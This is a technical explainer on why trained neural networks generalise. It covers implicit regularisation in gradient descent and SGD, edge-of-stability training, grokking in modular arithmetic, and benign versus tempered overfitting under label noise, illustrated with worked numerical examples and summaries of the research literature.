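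If the model can fit its data, the modified loss has the same lowest points as the original, since the gradient is zero there. The penalty can still change which of these points training reaches, because it changes the path training takes. In the model with output abx and loss (abx − y)², very small steps keep a² − b² constant. A finite step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²x²r², where η is the step size and r is the current error abx − y. The two weights therefore become closer in size while any error remains, and larger steps have a stronger effect. Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps in this model led to minima with smaller weights, which are also flatter.

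In Barrett and Dherin's networks for handwritten digits, larger steps were also associated with gentler slopes around the solution and better test accuracy. When they added the penalty explicitly, a ResNet-18 improved by more than 12 points on CIFAR-10. However, they stress that the penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape from a minimum, because the minima of the original loss are also minima of the modified loss.

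### The extra penalty from small batches

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the calculation to SGD. Suppose an epoch consists of m batches with losses L₁ to L_m, gradients g₁ to g_m and second derivatives H₁ to H_m. Each step starts from weights that the earlier steps have moved, which adds η²H_j g_k to the total movement for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j.

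Averaging over all orders gives half the sum over pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same total time gives half the sum over all pairs, including each batch paired with itself. SGD thus lacks the terms (η²/2)H_k g_k, and by the same argument as before this amounts to a penalty on the gradient of each batch. The modified loss is

L + (η/4m)·Σ‖∇L_k‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m)·Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

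Full-batch training lacks the last term, which penalises weights at which the gradients of different batches point in different directions. The term's average size is roughly proportional to η/B, so halving the batch size has about the same effect on it as doubling the step size.

A small example shows how this term can select a minimum. Suppose the model with output abx is trained on two examples, both with x = 1 but with labels 0 and 2. The average loss is lowest wherever ab = 1, and full-batch gradient descent can stop at any such point, for example near (4.01, 0.25). With SGD on one example per step, the errors stay near +1 and −1, so every step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 4η². With a step size of 0.01, less than 2% of the difference is left after 10,000 steps. The weights end up near (1, 1), where the curvature is about 4 instead of 32. If the two labels were identical, the errors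 would vanish at the minimum and a² − b² would stop shrinking.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32. Without the explicit penalty, test accuracy was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶. At a smaller step size of 2⁻⁹, adding the penalty improved test accuracy, and the best penalty strength was also 2⁻⁶, as the formula predicts.

In another experiment, they took several shorter steps on each batch before moving to the next. This preserves the random part of the movement to a first approximation but weakens the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, even though the network trained with 16 steps received 16 times as many updates. Together with Geiping and colleagues' results, this suggests that the randomness itself does little for generalisation, and that small-batch training helps through a systematic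 bias that accompanies the randomness.

The derivation assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It describes the average over many batch orders, not a single run. It fails completely near the point where training becomes unstable, and gradient descent often operates there.

### Why long steps rule out sharp minima

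Suppose the loss near a minimum is aw²/2, where a is the curvature. A gradient descent step with step size η changes w to (1 − ηa)w. If ηa is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, so each step moves w to the other side of the minimum and farther away from it. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle stably at a minimum where the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η.

A step size of 0.1 excludes minima with curvature above 20. At a curvature of 20, each step of size 0.09 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8, so the distance shrinks to about a tenth in ten steps. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the distance grows about sixfold in ten steps. Unlike the gradient penalty, this mechanism can push the weights out of a minimum.

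Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch training routinely reaches this limit. The largest curvature tends to rise to 2/η and then stay there or just above. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling in the long run. When they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the curvature rose again until it reached the new limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the largest curvature typically finishes just below 2/η.

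Gradient descent moves towards sharper regions here rather than flatter ones, until the step size prevents the curvature from rising further. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow, so gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 to keep the curvature under the stability limit of 2 divided by the step size.

Two details weaken the connection between the limit on curvature and generalisation. The cross-entropy loss becomes flatter as a network's predictions become more confident, so even a network that has memorised its data can eventually satisfy the limit. With SGD, the curvature doesn't level off at a fixed value, although large steps and small batches keep it lower.

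Momentum also changes the limit. For a step size of 0.1, standard momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 raises it from 20 to 38. The higher limit allows sharper minima, so the exclusion of sharp minima can't easily explain why momentum rescued the networks that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas had started from memorised random labels. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the largest curvature affects test error.

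### Where stability prevents overfitting

For one kind of network, the limit on curvature provably prevents overfitting. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with a single number as input, one hidden layer of rectified linear units and squared error. The output of such a network is a line with bends. They proved that at any stable minimum, the total change in slope cannot exceed

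1/η − 1/2

plus a term that grows with the label noise and the network's error. Bends near the edge of the data count for less.

Fitting noisy labels exactly takes far more bending than this. Suppose 100 points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and their labels have random errors of about 0.1. To pass through all of them, the line needs slopes of about 10 between neighbours and has to change direction at most of the points, so the total change in slope is around 1,000. A step size of 0.1 allows a total of about 10, ignoring the noise term and constants. For n points, the total needed grows like n². Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent can settle on an exact fit only if the step size is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is.

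As the number of training examples n grows, the difference between training and test error at stable minima shrinks to zero. If the training loss is also below the level of the label noise, the error relative to the true function falls like n^(−4/5), which is nearly the best possible rate. The step size takes the place of explicit regularisation, but it can regularise too strongly. In simulations, very large steps made the fitted line too simple to follow the true function.

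The guarantee holds only away from the edges of the data. It applies to every stable minimum, but it does not establish that gradient descent reaches one with a low enough training loss, although gradient descent did so in the simulations.

### Flat solutions that fail in high dimensions

The guarantee becomes very weak as the number of input variables grows. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that for d input variables spread evenly through a ball, the worst-case error of stable minima shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), ignoring constants. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many examples with 9 input variables and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 99.

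A network can meet the limit on curvature and still memorise, by using units that respond to very few examples. Let w_k be the incoming weights of hidden unit k and v_k its outgoing weight. Stability then implies

Σ|v_k|·‖w_k‖·g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L),

where R is the greatest length of any input and L is the training loss. For units that respond to only a few examples, the factor g_k contains the square of the share of training examples that activate the unit. This square is 2,500 times smaller for a unit active on 1% of the examples than for one active on half of them. Such a unit can therefore have enormous weights while hardly affecting the curvature, which is an average over all examples.

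In high dimensions these units are easy to create, because a flat cut near the surface of a ball can separate a few points from all the others. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call the result "neural shattering" and observed it in simulations. Gradient descent with a large step size reached a mean squared error of about 1.105, while training with weight decay (an explicit penalty on squared weights) reached 0.055, so the large step size was not a substitute for weight decay here. Weight decay applies in full to large weights, however few examples activate the unit.

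### How the shape of the data decides

Image networks trained without weight decay usually succeed, although these theorems seem to predict that they should fail because photographs have thousands of pixel values. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) argue that the outcome depends on how easily a network can cut the data into small groups, which they call the data's shatterability.

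Suppose all inputs lie on a few lines through a space with 1,000 dimensions. A unit's flat boundary crosses each line at one point, and the unit is active on everything to one side. Except near the ends of a line, it can't respond to one example without responding to many others. Large weights therefore count heavily towards the limit on curvature, so the network has to rely on patterns that many examples share. If the inputs instead lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, a unit can cut off a cap that contains a single example, and the network can store that example's label separately.

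Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that for data spread evenly within a few m-dimensional discs, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. For data on a sphere, they construct networks that fit any labels exactly and still satisfy the curvature limit. Between these extremes, the guarantees weaken as more of the data lies near the surface.

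This offers an explanation for why Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels sooner when the images were pure noise than when they were real photographs. Random noise in many dimensions lies close to a sphere, whereas photographs probably have a simpler structure. The explanation is only qualitative. If photographs had an effective dimension of 10, the factor n^(−1/(2m+4)) would be 0.64 for 50,000 examples, far too large to explain the accuracy of real networks. The theorems also cover only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and the construction for the sphere needs about as many hidden units as examples.

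### When SGD prefers sharp minima

In the example with labels 0 and 2, the noise from single-example steps led to the flattest minimum. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that this depends on the model having only one output. They analyse linear networks of any depth, trained on labels generated by a linear rule with added noise. Following the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, they assume that SGD with small steps ends at the minimum with the smallest average squared batch gradient, and they calculate the exact total curvature there.

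If the label noise is equally strong and independent in all outputs, SGD ends at the flattest minimum. If the noise is uneven, SGD ends at a sharper one, and the sharpness has no upper limit as the imbalance grows. For example, suppose a two-layer network is trained to copy two independent inputs to two outputs, with label noise of standard deviation 1 on one output and 10 on the other. The formula gives a total curvature 2.3 times the minimum. If the noise on the second output is 100 times as strong as on the first, the total curvature is about 18 times the minimum.

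The reason is that noise reaches the weights by two routes. Errors at an output affect the first layer in proportion to the outgoing weights, so small outgoing weights are best for the noisy output. They affect the second layer in proportion to the hidden units' signals, so small signals also help. Because the clean output passes back little noise even through a large outgoing weight, SGD can use one there to make up for a small signal. In the flattest minimum, all these weights are 1. In the minimum that SGD favours, the path to the clean output has weights of about 0.4 and 2.7, which makes the loss steeper.

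In experiments by Xu and colleagues, uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, which confirmed the main prediction. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch training. They suggest that language models may sharpen for the same reason, since some words are much easier to predict than others. The theory covers only small steps, and they note that very large steps might suppress the sharpening.

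In the linear model, if the training inputs span every direction, flat and sharp minima all compute the same function and so have the same test error. SGD's preference for flat minima also requires some training error to remain at the minimum, because SGD stops moving once the network fits every label exactly.

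## Networks that memorise first and generalise later

On some tasks, a network first reaches an overfitted minimum where it gets every training example right, stays near it for thousands of steps, and then moves to one that generalises. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The usual example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on part of it, such as 30%, and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show which numbers are neighbours. The network can fit the training set by finding the rule or by storing every sum separately, which doesn't help with the rest of the table.

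In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to approach 100%.

The same run reached both kinds of minimum, the overfitted one early and the generalising one late. Being easy to reach and being preferred in the long run are different properties, and most experiments can't separate them. Anyone who stopped this run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that training favours overfitting. If solutions that use the rule occupy more volume in weight space than solutions that memorise, training found the smaller region first, which counts against Mingard and colleagues'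 proposal that a search tends to find large regions before small ones.

The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on a table whose rows and columns are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and whose entries are the results of doing one rearrangement after another. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed made the median time to generalise 40 to 50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and new examples tended to rise together.

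Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. Compared with most of the alternatives, it more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also worked, but less well. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of their famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### The rule that the network learns

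Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the input pairs with weight decay and full batches, so there was no small-batch noise. The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 steps, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply at around 10,000.

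The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

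A single frequency would not separate the right answer well from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

Removing these frequencies from the outputs made the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues could therefore track the rule during training by removing the five frequencies and checking how much worse the network did on its training pairs. The drop in performance grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 steps, so the network was already learning the rule while its ordinary training and test losses were both nearly flat. Test loss fell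 suddenly only in the next stage, when the network lost what it had memorised and its weights shrank sharply.

Training on 60% or more of the table removed the delay, and with 20% or less the network had not generalised after 40,000 steps. The network also didn't generalise without weight decay or another regulariser, and it showed no sign of forming the rule.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

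In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the switch from memorising to generalising to the size of the weights that each solution needs. Cross-entropy rewards large outputs for the right answers, while weight decay penalises large weights. The total loss is lowest when the network relies on the solution that produces large outputs from small weights, which they call the more efficient one. Memorising needs larger weights with every added example, whereas the general rule already covers new examples and so needs weights of the same size for any training set.

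As an invented example, suppose that memorising one pair adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, and that implementing the rule adds 2,000 in total for equally confident answers.

| Training pairs | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Weight decay favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Memorising |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 3,800 | 2,000 | The rule |

The critical size in this example is 2,000 pairs. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so it doesn't change the critical size, although it may change how long the switch takes.

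Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for memorising and one for the rule, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. When both tables could grow equally fast, the simulated network generalised without a delay. When the rule's table needed larger weights than the memorising table to produce the same output, the network never generalised.

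They also measured how large the weights needed to be in real transformers. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, while networks that used only the rule did not. The size needed varied a lot between random starts, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than networks that used the rule.

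In this account, the memorised solution and the rule have the same loss only when the penalty on the weights is left out. With the penalty included, the rule has the lower total loss if the training set is above the critical size, and training passes slowly through the memorised solution on the way to the rule. Weight decay selects between two solutions that fit the data equally well, as it does in linear regression.

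### Taking data away from a network that generalises

On this account, weight decay should push a network that has learned the rule back to memorising if the network then trains on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training transformers on the whole table modulo 113, then continuing on random subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs.

With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, even though the networks had trained on all those pairs earlier and every label was correct. As Varma and colleagues predicted, accuracy changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the change occurred. They call this loss of accuracy "ungrokking". It is strong evidence for their account, because there is no obvious reason for a network that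 already fits the remaining examples to lose the rule unless memorising those examples takes smaller weights.

They also looked for networks near the critical size that ended up with a mixture of the two solutions. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six settled at a middling accuracy on new pairs. Others stayed there for millions of steps before generalising fully.

But the critical size depends on the network's starting weights as well as the task. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy on new ones, while networks whose starting weights already implemented the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. In a related comparison on small training sets, networks that started from the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training can miss the better solution even when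 solutions are judged by training loss.

An earlier result by Nanda and colleagues may not fit the prediction about the strength of weight decay. For addition modulo 53, their networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising such a small table needs only small weights, so weight decay has to be stronger to favour the rule. In the account of Varma and colleagues, stronger weight decay can't change which solution needs smaller weights, but the networks with weaker weight decay might have needed more time to generalise.

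### Why the switch takes so long

Linear regression with weight decay shows a similar delay on a small scale. The model soon fits its training example, but what remains of its starting weights shrinks much more slowly and makes predictions on new inputs less accurate.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this kind of model exactly for full-batch training with momentum. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

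(1 − β)/(ηλ),

where β is the momentum coefficient, η the step size and λ the strength of weight decay. Halving λ doubles the delay. Kim found the same scaling in networks that learn modular addition. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also observed grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so the effect doesn't require a neural network.

More weight decay is not always better. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 full-batch runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of step size and weight decay. The training set contained 368 of the 529 pairs. Four of the runs illustrate the possible outcomes.

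| Step size | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | Fitted the training pairs but did not generalise |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | Generalised, with 90% of new pairs right after 8,300 steps |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | Fitted the training pairs, then lost the fit |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | Never fitted the training pairs |

Some of the runs that only memorised might have generalised if trained for longer. The third outcome has a different cause, which is a penalty strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data at all.

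Another theory is that networks generalise once the overall size of their weights falls into a suitable range. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all generalised at about the same weight size. Changing the activation function made one network reach that size 6.9 times sooner without changing the size. But the switch to the rule could be causing the weights to shrink, rather than the reverse.

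### Generalising while the weights grow

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a case of delayed generalisation that neither the size of the weights nor weight decay can explain. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using full-batch gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network still fitted the training pairs long before it generalised, and its weights grew during training.

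Their explanation starts from the fact that small changes to the weights have a nearly linear effect on the output:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting point and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. As long as this holds, training amounts to linear regression on features that the random start has fixed. Researchers call this "lazy" training. It can fit the training data, but if the fixed features don't suit the task, it generalises badly. The network generalises later, when its weights have moved far enough to change the features.

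They tested this on a task with D input numbers where the target is the square of one particular combination of them. With fixed features, a network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, but with learned features it needs only about D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. If the number of training examples is between these two values, a network can generalise only after it has learned better features, so it may memorise the examples first.

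Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the training data, so the features hardly change at first. A small constant forces the features to change early. Scaling the output also worked on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights have a similar effect to a large constant, which could explain why Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found weight size so important.

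Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect, but did not test, that gradient descent has an implicit bias that also favours efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why removing weight decay slows the switch but doesn't always prevent it.

### When rounding errors stop training

Many networks fail to generalise on these tasks without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace some of these failures to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

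The usual softmax function turns outputs z into probabilities by dividing each eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ over all answers. Once a network gets every training example right, the gradient soon mostly scales up its outputs, which keeps lowering cross-entropy. But in the common 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. If the output for the right answer is 20 higher than the others, each of the other terms in the sum is only e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹) times the right answer's term. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's output.

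Without weight decay, a network with two hidden layers that trained on 40% of the table modulo 113 did no better than chance on new pairs. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive outputs. The network then generalised after a delay, still without weight decay, and its weights grew substantially. With the ordinary softmax and somewhat more data, accuracy on new pairs started to rise but stopped when rounding errors set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers.

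So a network trained without weight decay may stay at an overfitted minimum because the computer has rounded its gradient to zero. That wouldn't show that gradient descent favours that minimum. Rounding could also explain the failures that Nanda and colleagues saw without weight decay.

Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which stops the network from lowering its loss by scaling them up. With this change, SGD reached 100% accuracy on new pairs within 400 steps, without overfitting first. They argue that weight decay works mainly by preventing this scaling. However, the remaining steps are at right angles to the weights, so they barely change the weights' overall size. The experiment with the modified softmax is therefore better evidence that generalisation doesn't require small weights.

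Squared error avoids the problem because outputs that are too large increase the loss. This may be why Kumar and colleagues didn't need weight decay. But Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer don't generalise in such settings, so rounding errors can't explain every failure.

### Slow movement towards larger regions

Fan and colleagues measured individual minima in modular arithmetic, so they couldn't tell whether the rule or memorised solutions fill more of weight space in total. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated the total volumes in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* with a form of Wang-Landau sampling, as Yang and colleagues had done for other tasks. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the table modulo 67 and limited the range of the weights.

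| Task modulo 67 | Does training generalise? | Do the most common networks with low training loss generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| x² + y | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| x³ + xy² + y | No | No |

In the first two tasks, the most common networks were also much more accurate on new pairs than the networks that AdamW passed through at the same training loss. These results support the volume hypothesis as a claim about the loss landscape, and the hypothesis also correctly predicts the failure on the third task. But they also show that training can stay far from the typical network for a long time, so volume is a poor predictor of where a short run will end.

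Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an ordered state. Training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorised solution, then drifts slowly towards the larger region. They found no drop in volume that the network would have to cross to get from one solution to the other. That rules out a barrier when networks are described only by their training loss and test accuracy, but there could still be obstacles between particular settings of the weights that these two measures don't show.

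The comparison with glass does not explain what pushes the network towards the larger region. Heat moves the molecules in glass at random, so they are likely to end up in the most numerous states. Zhang, Shang and colleagues followed the training set-up of Nanda and colleagues, which has weight decay and no small-batch noise. Weight decay could therefore be causing the drift in their AdamW runs, with the larger region happening to lie in the same direction.

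Their other experiments separate volume from weight size somewhat better. Holding the length of the weights at 30 removed most of the delay and kept AdamW close to the most common networks. They then built an optimiser, WanD, that adds random motion and steers by an estimate of the volume at each training loss. Without a regulariser, it learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. The length of the weights rose to about 175 during this run, so small weights are not necessary for the rule. However, WanD is sensitive to its settings, and they tested it only on arithmetic.

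Zhang, Shang and colleagues suggest that volume is a better measure of efficiency than the size of the weights. A network that uses the rule needs only some of its units, so the remaining weights can vary freely and the solution takes up more volume. Buzaglo and colleagues gave the same reason for why simple functions are common among random networks.

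## Wrong labels and the cost of fitting them exactly

In modular addition, the true rule fits every correctly labelled training example, so a network can fit them all and still generalise. If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits every example must depart from the rule on the mislabelled ones. How much this harms generalisation depends on how far the network also departs from the rule on other inputs.

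The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of labels are wrong in both the training and test sets. Even the true rule would then disagree with 10% of the test labels. With plenty of training data, the nearest example almost always has the same true class as the new input, so the copied label disagrees with the test label when exactly one of the two is wrong. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the test labels were all correct, the method would get 10% of them wrong and the true rule would get none wrong.

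More data can't improve on this, because the nearest example's label is wrong 10% of the time however close the example is. A majority vote among the 11 nearest examples would almost solve the problem, since at least six of their labels would have to be wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But the vote would not fit every training label.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

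In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by the test error they approach as the training set grows without limit.

| Type | Classification with K equally common classes | Regression with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lowest possible error | Lowest possible error |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, but better than guessing | Above the lowest possible, but finite |
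| Catastrophic | Same as guessing, 1 − 1/K | Infinite |

Nearest neighbour and joining noisy points with straight lines are both tempered. Passing a high-degree polynomial through all the points is catastrophic, because the curve swings wildly between them.

Neural networks that fit all their noisy labels were also tempered. Mallinar and colleagues flipped various shares of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles. As the training set grew, test error levelled off above the best possible value, and it was higher when more labels were wrong. The same happened on an artificial task where the right answer was the same for every input. The error against correct test labels rose roughly one for one with the share of wrong training labels, as it does for nearest neighbour.

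### How a linear model can hide noise

Linear regression can do better. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest solution that fits the data exactly, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. This solution can fit wrong labels and still predict well when the inputs vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the useful information, and slightly in many others.

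The model can use the many weak directions to fit the noise. Suppose there are p of them, each with variance v, and n training examples.

1. Let u be the part of one training input that lies in the weak directions. Adding e·u/‖u‖² to the weights changes the output for that example by e, which is enough to fit an error of size e in its label.
2. The squared length of u is about pv. For a new input with weak part u′, the product u·u′ is typically only about v√p, so the correction changes the output for the new input by about e/√p.
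3. The n corrections have random signs, so together they change that output by about e√(n/p). The squared error they add is about e²n/p.

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, the model fits every wrong label, but doing so adds only about 1% of the noise variance to its error on new inputs.

The theorem covers any pattern of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

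σ²·(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

to the test error. Here σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of strong directions and the sums run over all the others. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k weights from n examples. R is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if all are equally weak and is smaller if they are uneven. The noise is therefore harmless if there are far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak directions than examples, with variances that are not too uneven. The weak directions must also have little variance in total compared with n times that of the strongest direction. Otherwise the smallest solution uses them to fit the true signal as well, and that part of the fit is useless on new inputs.

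These conditions are easiest to meet if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples. If the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, those variances must shrink at almost exactly the right rate. A variance of 1/(i·ln²(i + 1)) in the i-th direction works, but 1/i² does not. Mallinar and colleagues argue that real tasks are more like the fixed case, since collecting more photographs doesn't add pixels to each one.

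They calculated the test error of kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite set of features. If the variance of the i-th feature shrinks like 1/i^α, with α above 1, the squared error on noisy test labels approaches ασ², where σ² is the unavoidable error from label noise. At α = 2, the error is therefore twice the unavoidable error. If the variances shrink much faster, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic. Adding a fixed penalty on the squared weights makes all these cases benign, because the model no longer has to fit the noisy labels exactly. The calculation relies on approximations from physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

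Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly. Whether overfitting is benign can also depend on more than the variances. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), solutions that minimise other measures of size, such as the sum of absolute weights, can overfit benignly for Gaussian inputs but not for others, or the reverse.

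### Random networks that fit noisy labels

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that Guess and Check generalises when a small network can produce all the labels, which assumes that none are wrong. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, extended the argument to noisy labels. If each of two-class labels is wrong with probability ε, independently of the input, then a random network that fits the training set has an expected error close to

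2ε(1 − ε)

on equally noisy test labels. For ε = 10% this is 18%, the same as for nearest neighbour. The smallest network that fits the data has the same error.

A simplified calculation suggests why random networks don't confine their mistakes to the wrongly labelled examples. Suppose a random network follows the true rule except on a random share q of all inputs. With 1,000 training examples, 100 of them wrongly labelled, it matches all the labels with probability q¹⁰⁰(1 − q)⁹⁰⁰. This probability is largest at q = 10%, where it is more than 10⁶² times its value at q = 1%. Some networks that fit this training set make few mistakes on new inputs, but most are wrong on about 10% of them.

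The actual proof constructs a network that combines the true rule with a compact part that memorises which labels are wrong. For N examples, this part needs about N·H(ε) weights, each 0 or 1, where H(ε) = −ε·log₂ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε) is the number of bits of information in one noisy label. At ε = 10%, this is 0.47 bits per example. Larger networks can contain the constructed network in enough ways for the bound to be useful, as in the argument of Buzaglo and colleagues. If the label errors depend on the input, the guarantee is weaker, and the expected error at ε = 10% is at most about 28%.

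For the volume hypothesis, this means that volume can protect a network from catastrophic overfitting but cannot make overfitting benign. The theorem applies only to networks with at least 16 layers, binary inputs, and layers wider than about N^(3/4) units, with the total number of units well below N. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these sizes may be impractical for real data.

The formula resembles the results for trained ResNets, but SGD and random sampling need not do equally well on noisy data. When a fifth of the labels were random, SGD did much worse than the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used to approximate random sampling.

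### The peak where a model can barely fit its data

Label noise raises error on new inputs the most when a model has only just enough weights to fit the noise. Suppose there are 100 training examples whose labels are pure noise, so the best prediction is always 0, and each input is p independent standard Gaussian numbers. We fit them by linear regression, choosing the smallest solution when several fit equally well. This adds the following expected error on new inputs, as a multiple of the noise variance.

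| Weights p | Fits all 100 labels? | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.11 |
| 50 | No | 1.0 |
| 90 | No | 10 |
| 110 | Yes | 11 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.11 |

At exactly 100 weights the expected error is infinite, because only one setting of the weights fits the labels and those weights are often enormous. With 1,000 weights there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights adds little error. But this example makes large models look better than they should, because its labels don't depend on the inputs. If they did, the smallest solution with 1,000 weights would recover only about a tenth of the true weights.

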